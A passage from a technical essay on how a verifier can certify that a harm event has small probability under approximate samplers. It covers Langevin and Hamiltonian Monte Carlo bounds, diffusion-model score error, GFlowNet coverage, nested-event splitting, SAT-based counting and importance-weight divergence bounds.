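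Kook and colleagues have a bound for non-convex sets that holds from any starting point in the set. But it counts only completed iterations, because their proof that step 2 rarely needs many candidates uses convexity. The number of iterations also depends on the log-Sobolev constant. For a set shaped like two large rooms joined by a corridor, this constant grows without limit as the corridor narrows. A verifier who doesn't know whether the set has such a corridor can't say how many iterations are enough.

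### Unknown constants

Even for a convex body, we can't tell from the theorems when to stop sampling, because the step counts in Kook and Zhang's proofs contain constants whose values nobody has worked out. The proofs establish how the number of steps grows with d, but not whether a given run of a billion steps is long enough. Certifying that would require a version with explicit values for the constants.

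The inputs to the formulas can be just as hard to find. They include a ball inside the body, a ball around it, and often a bound on its average squared radius. If the body is too elongated, a preprocessing algorithm has to make it rounder first. That algorithm is also random, and any chance that it fails unnoticed weakens the certificate.

Coupling from the past avoids all of this because, once the copies merge, we know the run was long enough. The 40-bit chain also avoids it if we wait for the last bit. I think being able to check a run using only the run itself is a strong reason to prefer exact methods wherever the target allows them.

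### Floating-point arithmetic

The proofs assume real numbers and perfect randomness, which computers don't have. A program that seeds its random-number generator with 32 bits can produce at most 2³² different runs. For the 40-bit chain, one draw per seed can therefore reach at most one in 256 of the states. The program's separation is then 1, while the ideal chain's is at most 0.0016.

Normal draws have a similar limit. The common Box–Muller method computes them from √(−2 ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the smallest positive u is 2⁻³², no draw is further than 6.66 from zero, so a harm event above that point never occurs in the samples, though its true probability is 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. If the smallest u is 2⁻⁵³, the limit is 8.57. The missing tail is harmless in cryptography, but it may contain the harm event whose probability a verifier is trying to estimate.

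For thresholds around 10⁻⁶, these gaps are small enough to add to the bound. Errors that build up over a long run are harder to control. In the 100-dimensional cube, about one uniform point in 10¹³ lies within 10⁻¹⁵ of a face, where rounding could make the program misjudge whether the point is inside. Over 10⁹ such tests, a worst-case proof would have to allow an additive error of about 10⁻⁴. The true effect is probably much smaller, but showing this would require analyzing the program as well as the algorithm.

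Mironov showed in 2012 that a relative privacy guarantee can fail in practice. Ordinary floating-point code for adding Laplace noise to a statistic can reveal the private value, because the set of numbers the code can output depends on that value. Exact samplers for discrete targets can avoid this problem. If the weights are fractions, rejection sampling and coupling from the past can run entirely in whole-number arithmetic and draw as many random bits as they need.

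## Pushing an additive error below the harm threshold

Relative guarantees exist only for targets with a convenient shape. TV guarantees are more common, and one is enough for a safety claim if its error ε is well below the threshold τ. How hard it is to make ε that small depends on where the error comes from.

If π is exactly the long-run distribution of a Markov chain, the only error is the influence of the starting point. This often fades geometrically:

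TV after n steps ≤ C · ρⁿ.

At ρ = 0.99, reducing this chain's error by a factor of a billion, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹², takes only ln(10⁹)/(−ln 0.99), or about 2,060, more steps. Other samplers have a bias that remains however long they run.

### Bias from the step size

A step of Langevin sampling moves the current point by h times the gradient of ln π, then adds normal noise with variance 2h. With infinitely small steps, the long-run distribution would be π. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm uses finite steps and does not correct the bias they introduce.

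For a standard normal target, each step multiplies the position by 1 − h before adding the noise, so the long-run variance is 1/(1 − h/2) instead of 1. This gives a TV error of about 0.12h. The chain also needs roughly ln(1/ε)/h steps to reduce the effect of its starting point to ε. Reaching an error of 10⁻³ therefore takes about 800 steps, and reaching 10⁻¹² takes about 3 × 10¹².

The bias is harmless for this target because it makes the output too wide, and π/q never exceeds 1.026 at h = 0.1. But the noise also blurs narrow features. If a spike of width 10⁻⁶ has probability 10⁻³ under π, its probability under the output with h = 0.01 is at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

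*Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm* (Pedrotti and Whalley, 2026) bounds the bias for strongly log-concave targets, where the curvature of −ln π lies between positive numbers α and β everywhere. The ratio κ = β/α is the condition number. In d dimensions, with h at most 1/β, the W₂ distance between π and the long-run distribution is at most 6h√(κβd). The algorithm needs about 12κ√d/ε steps, times a logarithm, to reach a W₂ error of ε in units of 1/√α. Earlier results required √d/ε times as many steps.

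Every constant in this bound has a known value. With d = 100, κ = 10 and a start within 10 units of the long-run distribution, reaching an error of 10⁻³ takes about 12 million steps, and reaching 10⁻¹² takes about 4 × 10¹⁶. A W₂ bound limits π(E) only if E has a safety margin. With a margin of one unit and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁴, which takes about 25 million steps to reach, the additive term is ε², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

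Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the point a random velocity and simulates its motion for a while before drawing a new velocity. The unadjusted version also has a step-size bias. *Tail-Sensitive KL and Rényi Convergence of Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Bou-Rabee, Mitra and Wibisono, 2026) proves that the unadjusted version reaches KL(q‖π) ≤ ε in about d^(3/4) · ε^(−1/4) gradient evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor, for strongly log-concave targets with smooth enough derivatives. For a Rényi divergence, again with the output first, the number of gradient evaluations grows like d^(3/2)/ε.

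Their bounds are meant to supply warm starts for other samplers. One of their examples compares a standard normal π with an output q that puts 1% of its probability on a second normal centred at 10. The TV distance is at most 0.01, but D₂(q‖π) is over 90, which makes q a very poor warm start. It would still be acceptable to a verifier, because π is never more than 1/0.99 times q.

### Removing the bias

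The Metropolis correction treats each step as a proposal. It compares the densities of π at the old and new points, adjusting for the probability of proposing the move in each direction. It then rejects just enough proposals to make π exactly the long-run distribution. The normalising sum cancels in the comparison.

Qin (2026), in *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm*, studies a version that draws a new step size at random for every move, uniformly between 0 and some maximum. With a fixed step size, some strongly log-concave targets make the chain much slower. With random sizes, the spectral gap, which is 1 − ρ for a suitable chain, is at least

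c / (κ√(d(1 + ln d + ln κ)))

for some universal constant c. To turn this into a TV bound, the chain must stay put half the time, which halves the gap. The maximum step size doesn't depend on ε, so one can simply run the same chain for longer.

A point with persistent velocity explores faster than one that diffuses. Oberdörster (2026), in *High-probability Uniform Mixing via Dobrushin Contraction and Accelerated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, proves that a Metropolis-adjusted method of this kind reaches a given TV error with computation that scales like √κ · d^(1/4), up to logarithms, instead of κ√d. The bound has an extra term that depends on how fast the curvature of ln π changes. The guarantee holds from a warm start, or from any point in a set D with probability at least 1 − δ under π. If d = 100 and δ = ε, reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² multiplies the bound by less than nine. But the theorem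 only proves that D exists, so a user without a warm start must still show that the starting point lies in D.

The Metropolis correction needs values of the density, not just its gradient. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions*, avoid this with a kind of rejection sampling. Suppose the method should accept a candidate with probability proportional to e^w, where w is an integral of gradients. A gradient at a random point along the path gives an estimate W whose average is w. If W always lies between −1 and 1, they proceed as follows:

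1. Draw a number J from a Poisson distribution with mean 2.
2. Compute J independent estimates W₁, …, W_J.
3. Accept the candidate with probability equal to the product of the terms (1 + Wⱼ)/2.

Averaged over J and the estimates, the acceptance probability is exactly e^(w−1), although nobody has computed w.

The current results for strongly log-concave or similar targets are as follows:

| Method | Further assumptions | Proved for | Cost as ε shrinks |
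| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolis-adjusted Langevin, random steps (Qin) | Finite χ² from start to target | TV, through χ²(q, π) | ln(1/ε) |
| Metropolis-adjusted kinetic Langevin (Oberdörster) | Smoothly changing curvature, good start | TV | Powers of ln(1/ε) |
| Gradient-only rejection (Chen and colleagues) | Log-Sobolev or Poincaré inequality in place of strong log-concavity | χ²(q, π) | Powers of ln(1/ε) |
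| Unadjusted Langevin (Pedrotti and Whalley) | None | W₂ | 1/ε, times a logarithm |
| Unadjusted Hamiltonian (Bou-Rabee and colleagues) | Smooth higher derivatives for KL | KL(q‖π) or D_α(q‖π) | ε^(−1/4) or 1/ε, times a logarithm |

### Using the divergence without converting it to TV

All the divergences in the table take the output as their first argument, so they can't give a relative bound on π(E). They can still give a much smaller additive error than the TV bound that people usually derive from them.

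The difference q(E) − π(E) is the average under π of (q/π − 1) times the indicator of E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most √(χ²(q, π) · π(E)), which shrinks as E becomes rarer. If q(E) = 0, this gives π(E) ≤ χ², whereas the TV bound gives only √χ²/2. To certify τ = 10⁻⁶ when q(E) = 10⁻⁷, any one of these is enough:

- TV at most 9 × 10⁻⁷
- χ²(q, π) at most 8.1 × 10⁻⁷
- KL(q‖π) at most 6.7 × 10⁻⁷

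The three numbers are similar, but the TV bound scales with the square root of the divergence. Going through TV requires √χ² to be at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, while the direct route allows 9 × 10⁻⁴. If √χ² shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step, the direct route takes about 620 fewer steps. For unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, going through TV requires a KL of 1.6 × 10⁻¹² and about 25 times as much computation as the direct route.

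### The rate and the constant in front

Using the formula C · ρⁿ requires upper bounds on both C and ρ. The starting distribution determines C, which is half of √χ²(start, π) in Qin's bound. A common start is a narrow normal distribution at the peak of π, for which χ² may be as large as κ^(d/2). With κ = 10 and d = 100, C could be around 5 × 10²⁴. At ρ = 0.99, it takes only about 5,700 steps to bring C · ρⁿ down to 1, if one has found the peak and knows κ.

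A bad bound on ρ adds more steps. In the same example, Qin's theorem implies that going from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² takes at most about 11,600/c steps. That is quick if c is 1, but if c is 0.001 the bound is 11.6 million steps, and the theorem doesn't give a value for c. Qin has also published the main proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A checked proof makes the theorem more trustworthy, but a verifier still needs numbers to put into it.

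The curvature bounds are easy to get for some posteriors, such as that of logistic regression with a normal prior. This posterior is strongly log-concave, and its curvature is at most the prior's plus a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, where X is the table of input data. With 1,000 data points, 100 independent inputs of variance 1, and a prior of variance 1, κ is at most about 430.

A posterior over programs, causal diagrams or neural networks usually has several peaks, so it isn't strongly log-concave. Estimating ρ from the run doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a chain mixes at a rate of 0.99 inside one cluster but moves to another only about once in 10⁹ steps. A run of a million steps will probably show only the 0.99 rate. The true gap is closer to 10⁻⁹, so the 2,060 extra steps become about 2 × 10¹⁰. If the other cluster contains the harm, the sampler will give the harm almost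 no probability while every measured quantity looks stable.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to sample from a data distribution. During training, a forward process gradually turns each example into noise, and a network learns the score, the gradient of the log-density, at every noise level. To generate a sample, the model starts from noise and uses the learned score to run the process backwards.

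The first general TV guarantees for this method date from 2022. As Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, restate them, the TV error is at most a constant times

e^(−T)·√KL(π‖N(0, I)) + poly(d, T)/N + ε_score·√T.

Here T is how long the forward process runs, N is the number of sampling steps, and ε_score is the root-mean-square error of the learned score. The first term arises because the forward process doesn't quite reach pure noise. The second is the step-size error.

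Theorists have since greatly reduced the number of steps needed to make the step-size error small. The 2022 theorems required on the order of 1/δ² steps for a sampling error of δ, and the standard sampler needs at least on the order of 1/δ. With Chen and colleagues' rejection method, the number of steps grows only as a power of ln(1/δ). Gatmiry, Chen and Salim (2026), in *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions*, achieve a similar rate by fitting low-degree polynomials to the score along the path, which lets the solver take long steps.

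The last term doesn't depend on N, so increasing N can't reduce the score error. Even a perfect simulation samples from the wrong distribution if the score is wrong. A better algorithm can't remove this floor either. Giapitzakis and colleagues construct two distributions and a single score function that is accurate to within ε_score for both, although the TV between them is of order ε_score·√min(d, ln K), where K is an upper bound on their Poincaré constants. An algorithm given only that score function can't tell which distribution is the target. Poincaré constants are large for distributions with bottlenecks. For two normal clusters 20 standard deviations apart, ln K is about 50, so in 50 or more dimensions the floor could be several times ε_score.

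They also show that the model estimates some averages more accurately than others. If π is a mixture of separate clusters, the model accurately reproduces averages that are the same in every cluster, but it may get the clusters' relative weights wrong. This fits evidence that image models produce convincing pictures in the wrong proportions. A harm event usually occurs in some clusters and not others, so its probability is the kind of average most likely to be inaccurate.

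### What an average score error can hide

Suppose π is a standard normal with a millionth of its probability moved to a second normal centred at 10. A network that learns only the large cluster gets the score wrong by about 10 inside the small one. This error occurs with probability 10⁻⁶, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. The event x ≥ 6 has probability about 10⁻⁶ under π, but the learned distribution q gives it about 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too small.

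Someone who measures the average error on 100,000 held-out examples has a 90% chance of seeing no example from the small cluster. The measured error is then practically zero. The theorem still holds because it uses the true average under π, but nobody has shown that this average is small.

Gatmiry and colleagues make a stronger assumption about the score, that the probability of its error exceeding z is at most 2e^(−z/ε_err) for every z. The missing cluster would show up under this condition, because ε_err would have to be at least 0.69, while the root-mean-square error is 0.01. But confirming the condition requires knowing the score where there are hardly any data.

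One advantage of the average is that it bounds KL(π‖q), the direction a verifier needs. Chen and colleagues prove that this divergence is at most a constant times δ² plus a weighted sum of the squared score errors. In the example with the missing cluster, KL(π‖q) is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. If q(E) were 10⁻⁹, a proof that KL(π‖q) was at most 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ would show that π(E) meets the threshold of 10⁻⁶. Converting the same KL bound to a TV bound would allow π(E) to be as high as 0.0017.

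In this theorem, π is the data distribution with a little noise added, because the sampler stops slightly early. Unless the original data have a smooth density, Chen and colleagues compare the sampler's output with them only through averages of bounded functions that change slowly. Like Wasserstein distance, this comparison gives no bound on the probability of an event.

### Flow networks and amortised inference

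Dalrymple and colleagues hope for neural samplers of theories, and generative flow networks are a candidate. The network builds an object, such as a causal diagram, one piece at a time, and should produce each object with probability proportional to a given reward. For a posterior, the reward is the prior times the likelihood. Training treats probability as a flow along the paths that build each object. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the network's flow along a path and the flow needed to match the reward. If the loss is zero on every path, the sampler is exact.

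Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the error when the loss is not zero:

KL(q‖π) + KL(π‖q) ≤ c · √(2 · R · loss).

For losses on whole paths, c is at most 2. R measures coverage as the largest ratio between how much a path contributes to the disagreement and how often training visits it. The sum includes KL(π‖q), so a small value would help a verifier.

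R can be very large when the harm is rare. Suppose one path leads to harm, with probability 10⁻³ under π but only 10⁻⁹ under the network, and all other paths are in the right proportions. If training uses the network's own samples, the average loss can be as low as 10⁻⁷, which makes training look nearly perfect, but R is about 5 × 10⁸. After a hundred million training samples, there is still a 90% chance that none of them includes the harmful path.

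Training on other paths can also lower R if the designer knows which ones to include. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) likewise finds that the number of training samples needed depends on how well they cover the target's likely paths. The failure can also affect likely outcomes. In an example from *Avoid What You Know* (2026), a network trained with some random exploration samples too often from a region it already fits well and misrepresents other high-probability regions.

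A flow network also has an error that longer training can't remove. Hu and colleagues define a residual, the part of the imbalance that no small change in the network's parameters can correct. Under their assumptions about smoothness and coverage, the KL error after t training steps is on the order of this residual plus 1/√t. Reducing the 1/√t term a thousandfold takes a million times as many steps. The residual is zero if the network stores every flow separately, but this is impossible for 10³⁰ theories.

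Amortised inference trains one network to produce a posterior for any dataset. A common method draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it, and trains the network to give high probability to that theory. The loss is the average of KL(π‖q) over simulated datasets, plus a constant. This is again the right direction of KL, but the constant is usually unknown, so we can't calculate the average KL from the loss.

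The average also includes datasets that nobody has observed. If the average KL is 10⁻³, up to 1% of datasets could still have a KL above 0.1, and the real data may be among them. A harmful theory with prior weight 10⁻⁶ generates only about one simulated dataset in a million. If the real world follows that theory, the network has to infer it from data unlike almost anything it was trained on.

### Splitting the harm event into nested events

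An additive error of 0.001 is large compared with a probability of 10⁻⁹ but small compared with 0.1. One can exploit this by approaching E through a series of nested events E₁ ⊃ E₂ ⊃ … ⊃ E₉ = E, each with a probability of about 0.1 given the one before. Then

π(E) = π(E₁) · π(E₂|E₁) · … · π(E₉|E₈).

For a standard normal and the event x ≥ 6, suitable levels are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6. Each factor is then about 0.1, so a sampler that estimates it to within 0.001 has a relative error of at most about 1%. Even if all nine errors go in the same direction, the product is within about 9% of the true value.

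The method also needs far fewer draws than counting harms among draws from π itself. With 90,000 independent draws per level, or 810,000 in total, each factor has a standard error of 0.001. The random errors at different levels partly cancel, so the product has a relative standard error of about 3%. Direct counting would take about 10¹² draws for the same precision, over a million times as many.

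Adding a margin to each factor gives a certificate. If all nine estimates are 0.1, and each gets a margin of 0.001 for the sampler's bias and 0.004 for chance, then π(E) ≤ 0.105⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ with about 99.97% confidence.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a TV error of 10⁻³ can't certify a threshold below 10⁻³, because the method assumes much more than one TV bound. The sampler must be accurate for π and for π conditioned on each of E₁ to E₈. E₈ has a probability of 10⁻⁸, so an error of 10⁻³ in the distribution given E₈ corresponds to a probability of 10⁻¹¹ under π. A sampler that draws from π with the harm removed has a TV error of 0.1 given E₈, so the assumption excludes it.

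The idea comes from *Random Generation of Combinatorial Structures from a Uniform Distribution* (1986), in which Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani show how to turn a nearly uniform sampler into an approximate counter. Suppose we want to count the valid strings of 100 bits. We sample valid strings, estimate how many begin with 1, and fix the first bit at its more common value. We then do the same for each later bit until one string remains. Multiplying the estimated fractions gives an estimate of that string's probability, and one divided by this estimate is approximately the number of valid strings. Each fraction is about one half or more, so an error of 0.001 in each changes the count by at most about 22%.

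Their method works for self-reducible problems, in which fixing one bit leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, so a sampler for the whole family of problems can also sample from every conditional distribution. Kook and Zhang recount that Dyer, Frieze and Kannan computed the volume of a convex body in 1991 using a sequence of distributions that grows from a small ball. Splitting needs only TV accuracy at each level, so it doesn't need the max-divergence guarantees of newer samplers for such sequences.

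Some continuous problems also meet the condition. If π is log-concave and E is the event that a weighted sum of the parameters exceeds a limit, every level is a convex set, and π restricted to it is still log-concave. Srinivasan, Wibisono and Wilson (2024) prove in *High-accuracy sampling from constrained spaces with the Metropolis-adjusted Preconditioned Langevin Algorithm* that a Metropolis-adjusted method can sample from certain distributions on convex sets with a running time that grows only polynomially in ln(1/ε).

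Learned samplers fit this approach less well. A diffusion model trained on π doesn't sample from π conditioned on E₈, and getting one training example in E₈ would take about a hundred million draws from π. One could train a new model at each level on samples from the previous level, but each model would need its own proof of accuracy.

The levels must also cover every route to E. Suppose they are based on how close a vehicle comes to a pedestrian. Collisions after a gradual approach have a probability of 10⁻⁹, and collisions caused by sudden brake failure, in situations that look safe until the failure, have a probability of 10⁻⁷. The brake-failure collisions make up only a millionth of E₁, but about 1% of E₅ and 99% of E. A sampler that starts each level from the previous level's draws and makes small changes may never find them. Its estimate would then be about 10⁻⁹, which is about 100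 times too low.

In this example, the sampler's TV error is negligible at the first level and grows to about 0.99 by the last. The reported fractions can all be close to 0.1, so they don't reveal the error. A level function that also measured brake wear might lead the sampler to the second route, but the designer would have to know the route exists.

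## Certifying a small probability when no sampler guarantee is available

If the target has neither a convenient shape nor known constants, a verifier can still try to bound π(E) from the definition of the model, without a sampler.

### Why no method works for every model

Suppose a program simulates the world forwards, making random choices, and E either happens in a run or doesn't. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 independent runs are enough to estimate the probability of E to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The number is the same whether the program makes ten random choices or ten million. Here q equals π, because running the program samples from π exactly.

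Relative accuracy is much harder. Take a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables, let the program set each variable by a fair coin toss, and let E be the event that the formula comes out true. If any assignment satisfies the formula, E has probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Otherwise its probability is zero. An estimate within a fixed factor of the true probability is positive only if the formula is satisfiable and zero if it isn't, so computing one would decide satisfiability. That problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that a finite number of simulation runs can guarantee relative accuracy only if the probability isn't zero, and that checking this is NP-hard.

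A verifier with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ doesn't need to distinguish a probability of zero from one of 10⁻³⁰. Three million forward runs without harm show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below 10⁻⁶. So for a program that only runs forwards, certifying a fixed threshold may take a lot of computation, but it doesn't require solving the satisfiability problem.

Conditioning on data changes this. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to approximate a conditional probability in a general Bayesian network, even to within an additive error (recounted in Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). Randomised algorithms don't help unless they can solve every NP problem efficiently.

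A small program shows why:

1. Toss a fair coin.
2. If it lands heads, set the 100 variables at random and keep the run only if the formula is true.
3. If it lands tails, toss 110 more coins and keep the run only if they all land heads.

The posterior is the distribution of the first coin among the runs we keep. If the formula is unsatisfiable, we never keep a run with heads, so the posterior probability of heads is zero. If it is satisfiable, we keep a run with heads with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a run with tails with probability 2⁻¹¹⁰, so the posterior probability of heads is at least 0.999. We could therefore tell the two cases apart using an estimate with an additive error of 0.4.

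The difficulty is that the evidence has a tiny probability. A posterior probability is a joint probability divided by the probability of the evidence. If only one assignment satisfies the formula, the evidence has probability 4 × 10⁻³¹, and an error of 10⁻³¹ in the joint probability can change the posterior by a quarter. If the evidence had probability 10⁻³, rejection sampling from the prior would give an exact posterior draw about once every thousand runs. But most real datasets are extremely improbable. For example, any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has probability about 10⁻³⁰¹.

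Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that the problem stays NP-hard with a single observed variable if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. As Huggins explains it, they also show that an efficient randomised algorithm can achieve relative accuracy if the probability of each value of a variable changes by only a limited factor when its parents' values change, even if the probabilities themselves are tiny.

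In likelihood weighting, for example, we fix the harm variable at "harm", simulate the other variables, and record the network's probability of harm given their values in each run. The average of these probabilities estimates the probability of harm. If a brake fails with probability between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ depending on the weather, 34 runs are enough for a relative standard error of 10%. Counting actual failures would take up to 10⁸ runs. We can fix observed variables in the same way, but their ranges of variation multiply. With ten fixed variables whose probabilities each vary by a factor of three, the same accuracy takes about 1.5 million runs in the worst case.

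The condition excludes deterministic rules, because they change a probability from 0 to 1. For example, if harm means that two vehicles occupy the same place, the harm variable is a deterministic function of their positions, and likelihood weighting does not help.

A specification that limits the increase in harm over a baseline can be even harder to certify. Feng, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems*, study models in which particles occupy the points of a network but never two neighbouring points. Under their conditions, efficient algorithms can sample from each model and approximate its normalising sum. But the difference between two such models in the probability that a given point is occupied is #P-hard to approximate, even to within a factor that grows polynomially with the network. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions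 of a logical formula. They can compute the difference with an additive error of ε, but their bound on the running time grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 10²⁴ for ε = 10⁻⁶.

### Counting with a satisfiability solver

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Satisfiability solvers search for an assignment that makes a formula true or prove that none exists, and they often succeed on very large formulas from hardware and software design. We can use them on a discrete world model by writing its random choices as fair coin tosses (a choice with probability 3/8 takes three tosses) and its data as a formula D that the tosses have to satisfy. If the formula H describes harm, then

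π(E) = (number of solutions of "D and H") / (number of solutions of D).

If the solver proves that "D and H" has no solution, π(E) is exactly zero. Many solvers also output a proof that a small independent program can check.

Otherwise we have to count the solutions, at least approximately. A random parity constraint covers about half of the variables, chosen at random, and requires either an even or an odd number of them to be true. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. An approximate counter adds constraints until the solver can list all the solutions that remain, then estimates the total by doubling their number once for each constraint. For example, about 64 constraints reduce a set of 2⁷⁰ solutions to about 64.

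This method's error is relative because a smaller set of solutions needs fewer constraints. If each of the two counts is within a factor of 1.1 of the truth with 99% confidence, then with 98% confidence π(E) is at most 1.21 times the estimated ratio, whether π(E) is 10⁻³ or 10⁻³⁰.

Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014) built the sampler UniGen on the same idea. Random parity constraints divide the solutions into small cells, and UniGen picks a cell at random, lists its solutions and returns one of them. It produces every solution with a probability within a factor of 1 + ε of the uniform probability, for any ε above 1.71. At best this gives π(E) ≤ 2.72 · q(E). UniGen sometimes returns no solution, but the guarantee already accounts for this, so there is no extra additive error. UniGen2 (2015) saves time by drawing several solutions from each cell, and UniGen3 (2020) uses a solver designed for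 parity constraints.

Certifying a threshold of 10⁻⁶ with UniGen takes about 8 million draws, none of which can show harm, and every new cell requires its own solver calls. Directly counting the solutions of "D and H" avoids this sampling, so it is the better use of the solver for a single harm event.

No useful limit is known on how long a solver call may take, and parity constraints over many variables are known to be hard for solvers. The method also requires writing the whole model as a formula. This is realistic for a communication protocol or a small causal diagram, but the formula for a neural network with millions of weights would be enormous.

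### What draws alone can show

If a sampler comes without a proof, testing can't establish a bound on its density ratio for all events, because some events are too rare to show up reliably in any given number of draws. Suppose two samplers differ only on an event that one produces with probability 10⁻⁶ and the other never produces, as with the sampler that redraws every harmful outcome. In 99% of tests with 10,000 draws, the event won't appear, so the test can't tell the samplers apart. Three million draws would probably reveal the event, but they would probably miss one with probability 10⁻⁹.

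Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, found the same obstacle for pure privacy, which is a bound of this kind. Someone who can only run an algorithm and look at its output can't verify pure privacy with any finite number of runs. Weaker guarantees are testable, but they show that an attacker can efficiently break any guarantee that a tester can efficiently verify, because a guarantee loose enough to test quickly allows differences between outputs that are large enough to detect quickly.

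Statisticians often check Bayesian software with simulation-based calibration. They draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, run the inference method on the data, and record the original parameter's rank among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions, all ranks should be equally common. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) points out that any fixed number of repetitions may miss errors confined to a region of very low probability. If the harmful theories have a prior weight of 10⁻⁶, a thousand repetitions have only a 0.1% chance of simulating data from any of them.

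When both distributions have explicit formulas, even a very small TV distance can be estimated. Feng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions*, consider mixtures of a few components, each with independent coordinates. Direct simulation estimates the TV distance between two such mixtures with an additive error, which can be far larger than a distance of 10⁻⁹. They instead construct a coupling whose probability of disagreement they can calculate, and which is larger than the TV distance by at most a polynomial factor. They then estimate the ratio of the TV distance to this probability by sampling only from the cases where the two draws disagree. The TV distance is the product of the calculated probability and this ratio, which is large enough to estimate, much as in the method of nested events.

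This gives relative accuracy, so it could confirm that an approximation's TV error is 10⁻⁹, which is small enough for a threshold of 10⁻⁶. For a pair of two-component mixtures on 100 bits, the running-time bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps for 10% accuracy, ignoring constants.

### Estimating a divergence from weights

In variational inference we know the density of q, and we know π up to its normalising constant Z. For a draw x from q, let the weight w(x) be the unnormalised density of π divided by q(x). The average weight is Z, and

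D₂(π‖q) = ln E_q[w²] − 2 ln Z.

Huggins and colleagues, whose Wasserstein bounds for variational inference came up earlier, get those bounds from an estimate of this divergence. Since Z is unknown, they replace ln Z by E_q[ln w], which is never larger. So

D₂(π‖q) ≤ ln E_q[w²] − 2 E_q[ln w].

This is the direction a verifier needs, and both averages are over draws from q, so it looks like a way to certify any approximation with a known density.

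The inequality is correct, but using it requires estimating its right-hand side. Suppose π gives E probability 10⁻³, q gives it 10⁻⁹, and the two distributions agree otherwise. The density ratio is 0.999 outside E and a million inside, so E_q[w²]/Z² is about 1,001 and D₂ is 6.9. Nearly all of that average comes from draws inside E, but a sample of 100,000 draws has a 99.99% chance of containing none. In that case, all the weights are equal and the estimated bound is exactly zero. A common diagnostic, which fits a curve to the largest weights, would not detect the problem.

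A verifier needs three billion draws to have a 95% chance of finding one of the large weights. A verifier who can't make that many draws needs a proven upper bound on the weights inside E.

Bounding Z from below is much easier. The weights are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the average of any number of them exceeds 2Z with probability at most one half. If we take ten independent batches and halve the smallest batch average, the result is a lower bound on Z with 99.9% confidence. Missing the rare large weights only lowers this bound, so it stays valid. The same guarantee holds for draws from any distribution that has a known density and that we can sample exactly, even if it approximates π poorly, though a poor choice makes the bound looser.

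### A bound from the prior

The prior is one distribution that we can usually sample exactly, and its weights are the likelihoods. The posterior probability of E is the total of prior times likelihood over E, divided by the evidence Z. Replacing every likelihood in E by the largest one, L_E, gives

π(E) ≤ (L_E / Z) · prior(E).

If E has prior probability 10⁻⁹, no likelihood exceeds 1, and the evidence is at least 10⁻³, then π(E) is at most 10⁻⁶. If each theory only assigns a probability to harm, prior(E) is the average of those probabilities under the prior, and L_E is the largest likelihood of any theory that gives harm a nonzero probability.

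To use the bound, we must prove that prior(E) is small. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ by counting harms would take three billion forward runs with no harm. If the evidence is 10⁻³, rejection sampling would turn those same runs into about three million exact posterior draws, enough to certify directly that the posterior probability of E is below 10⁻⁶. So the bound saves work only if we can show that prior(E) is small in another way, such as by analysing the model or using the method of nested events, or if L_E is well below 1.

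Replacing L_E with 1 soon makes the bound useless as data accumulate. Ten fair coin tosses reduce the evidence to about 10⁻³, and every further toss doubles the bound. After 30 tosses the bound exceeds 1.

With the actual L_E, the bound depends on how well the harmful theories fit the data. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias with a uniform prior, and E is the event that the bias is above 0.9. E has a prior probability of 0.1, but after 100 tosses with 50 heads, the likelihood at 0.9 is so low that the bound is 5.3 × 10⁻²³. If E instead contained the best-fitting bias, L_E/Z would be about 8 after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000, the same factor as for rejection sampling from the prior.

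When the theories are discrete, the evidence Z is at least any single theory's prior weight times its likelihood. If we can find a harmless theory with prior weight 10⁻³ that fits the data at least as well as every harmful one, then π(E) is at most 1,000 · prior(E), however much data there is. But if there are many harmful theories, one may fit better by chance. A harmful theory that contains a copy of the data has a likelihood of 1, so it raises L_E to 1 for the whole of E, even if its own prior weight is negligible.

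An average avoids this problem. If the true theory generates the data, the average over E of each theory's likelihood, divided by that of the true theory, has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

π(E) ≤ prior(E) / (δ · prior weight of the true theory).

With δ = 0.05, a prior weight of 0.02 for the true theory and prior(E) = 10⁻⁹, this is again 10⁻⁶, for any amount of data. The reasoning is close to the proof of Bengio and colleagues' harm bound. However, it assumes a lower limit on the prior weight of the true theory, and it can fail for up to one dataset in twenty, with no indication of which ones.

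### Cutting the event into pieces

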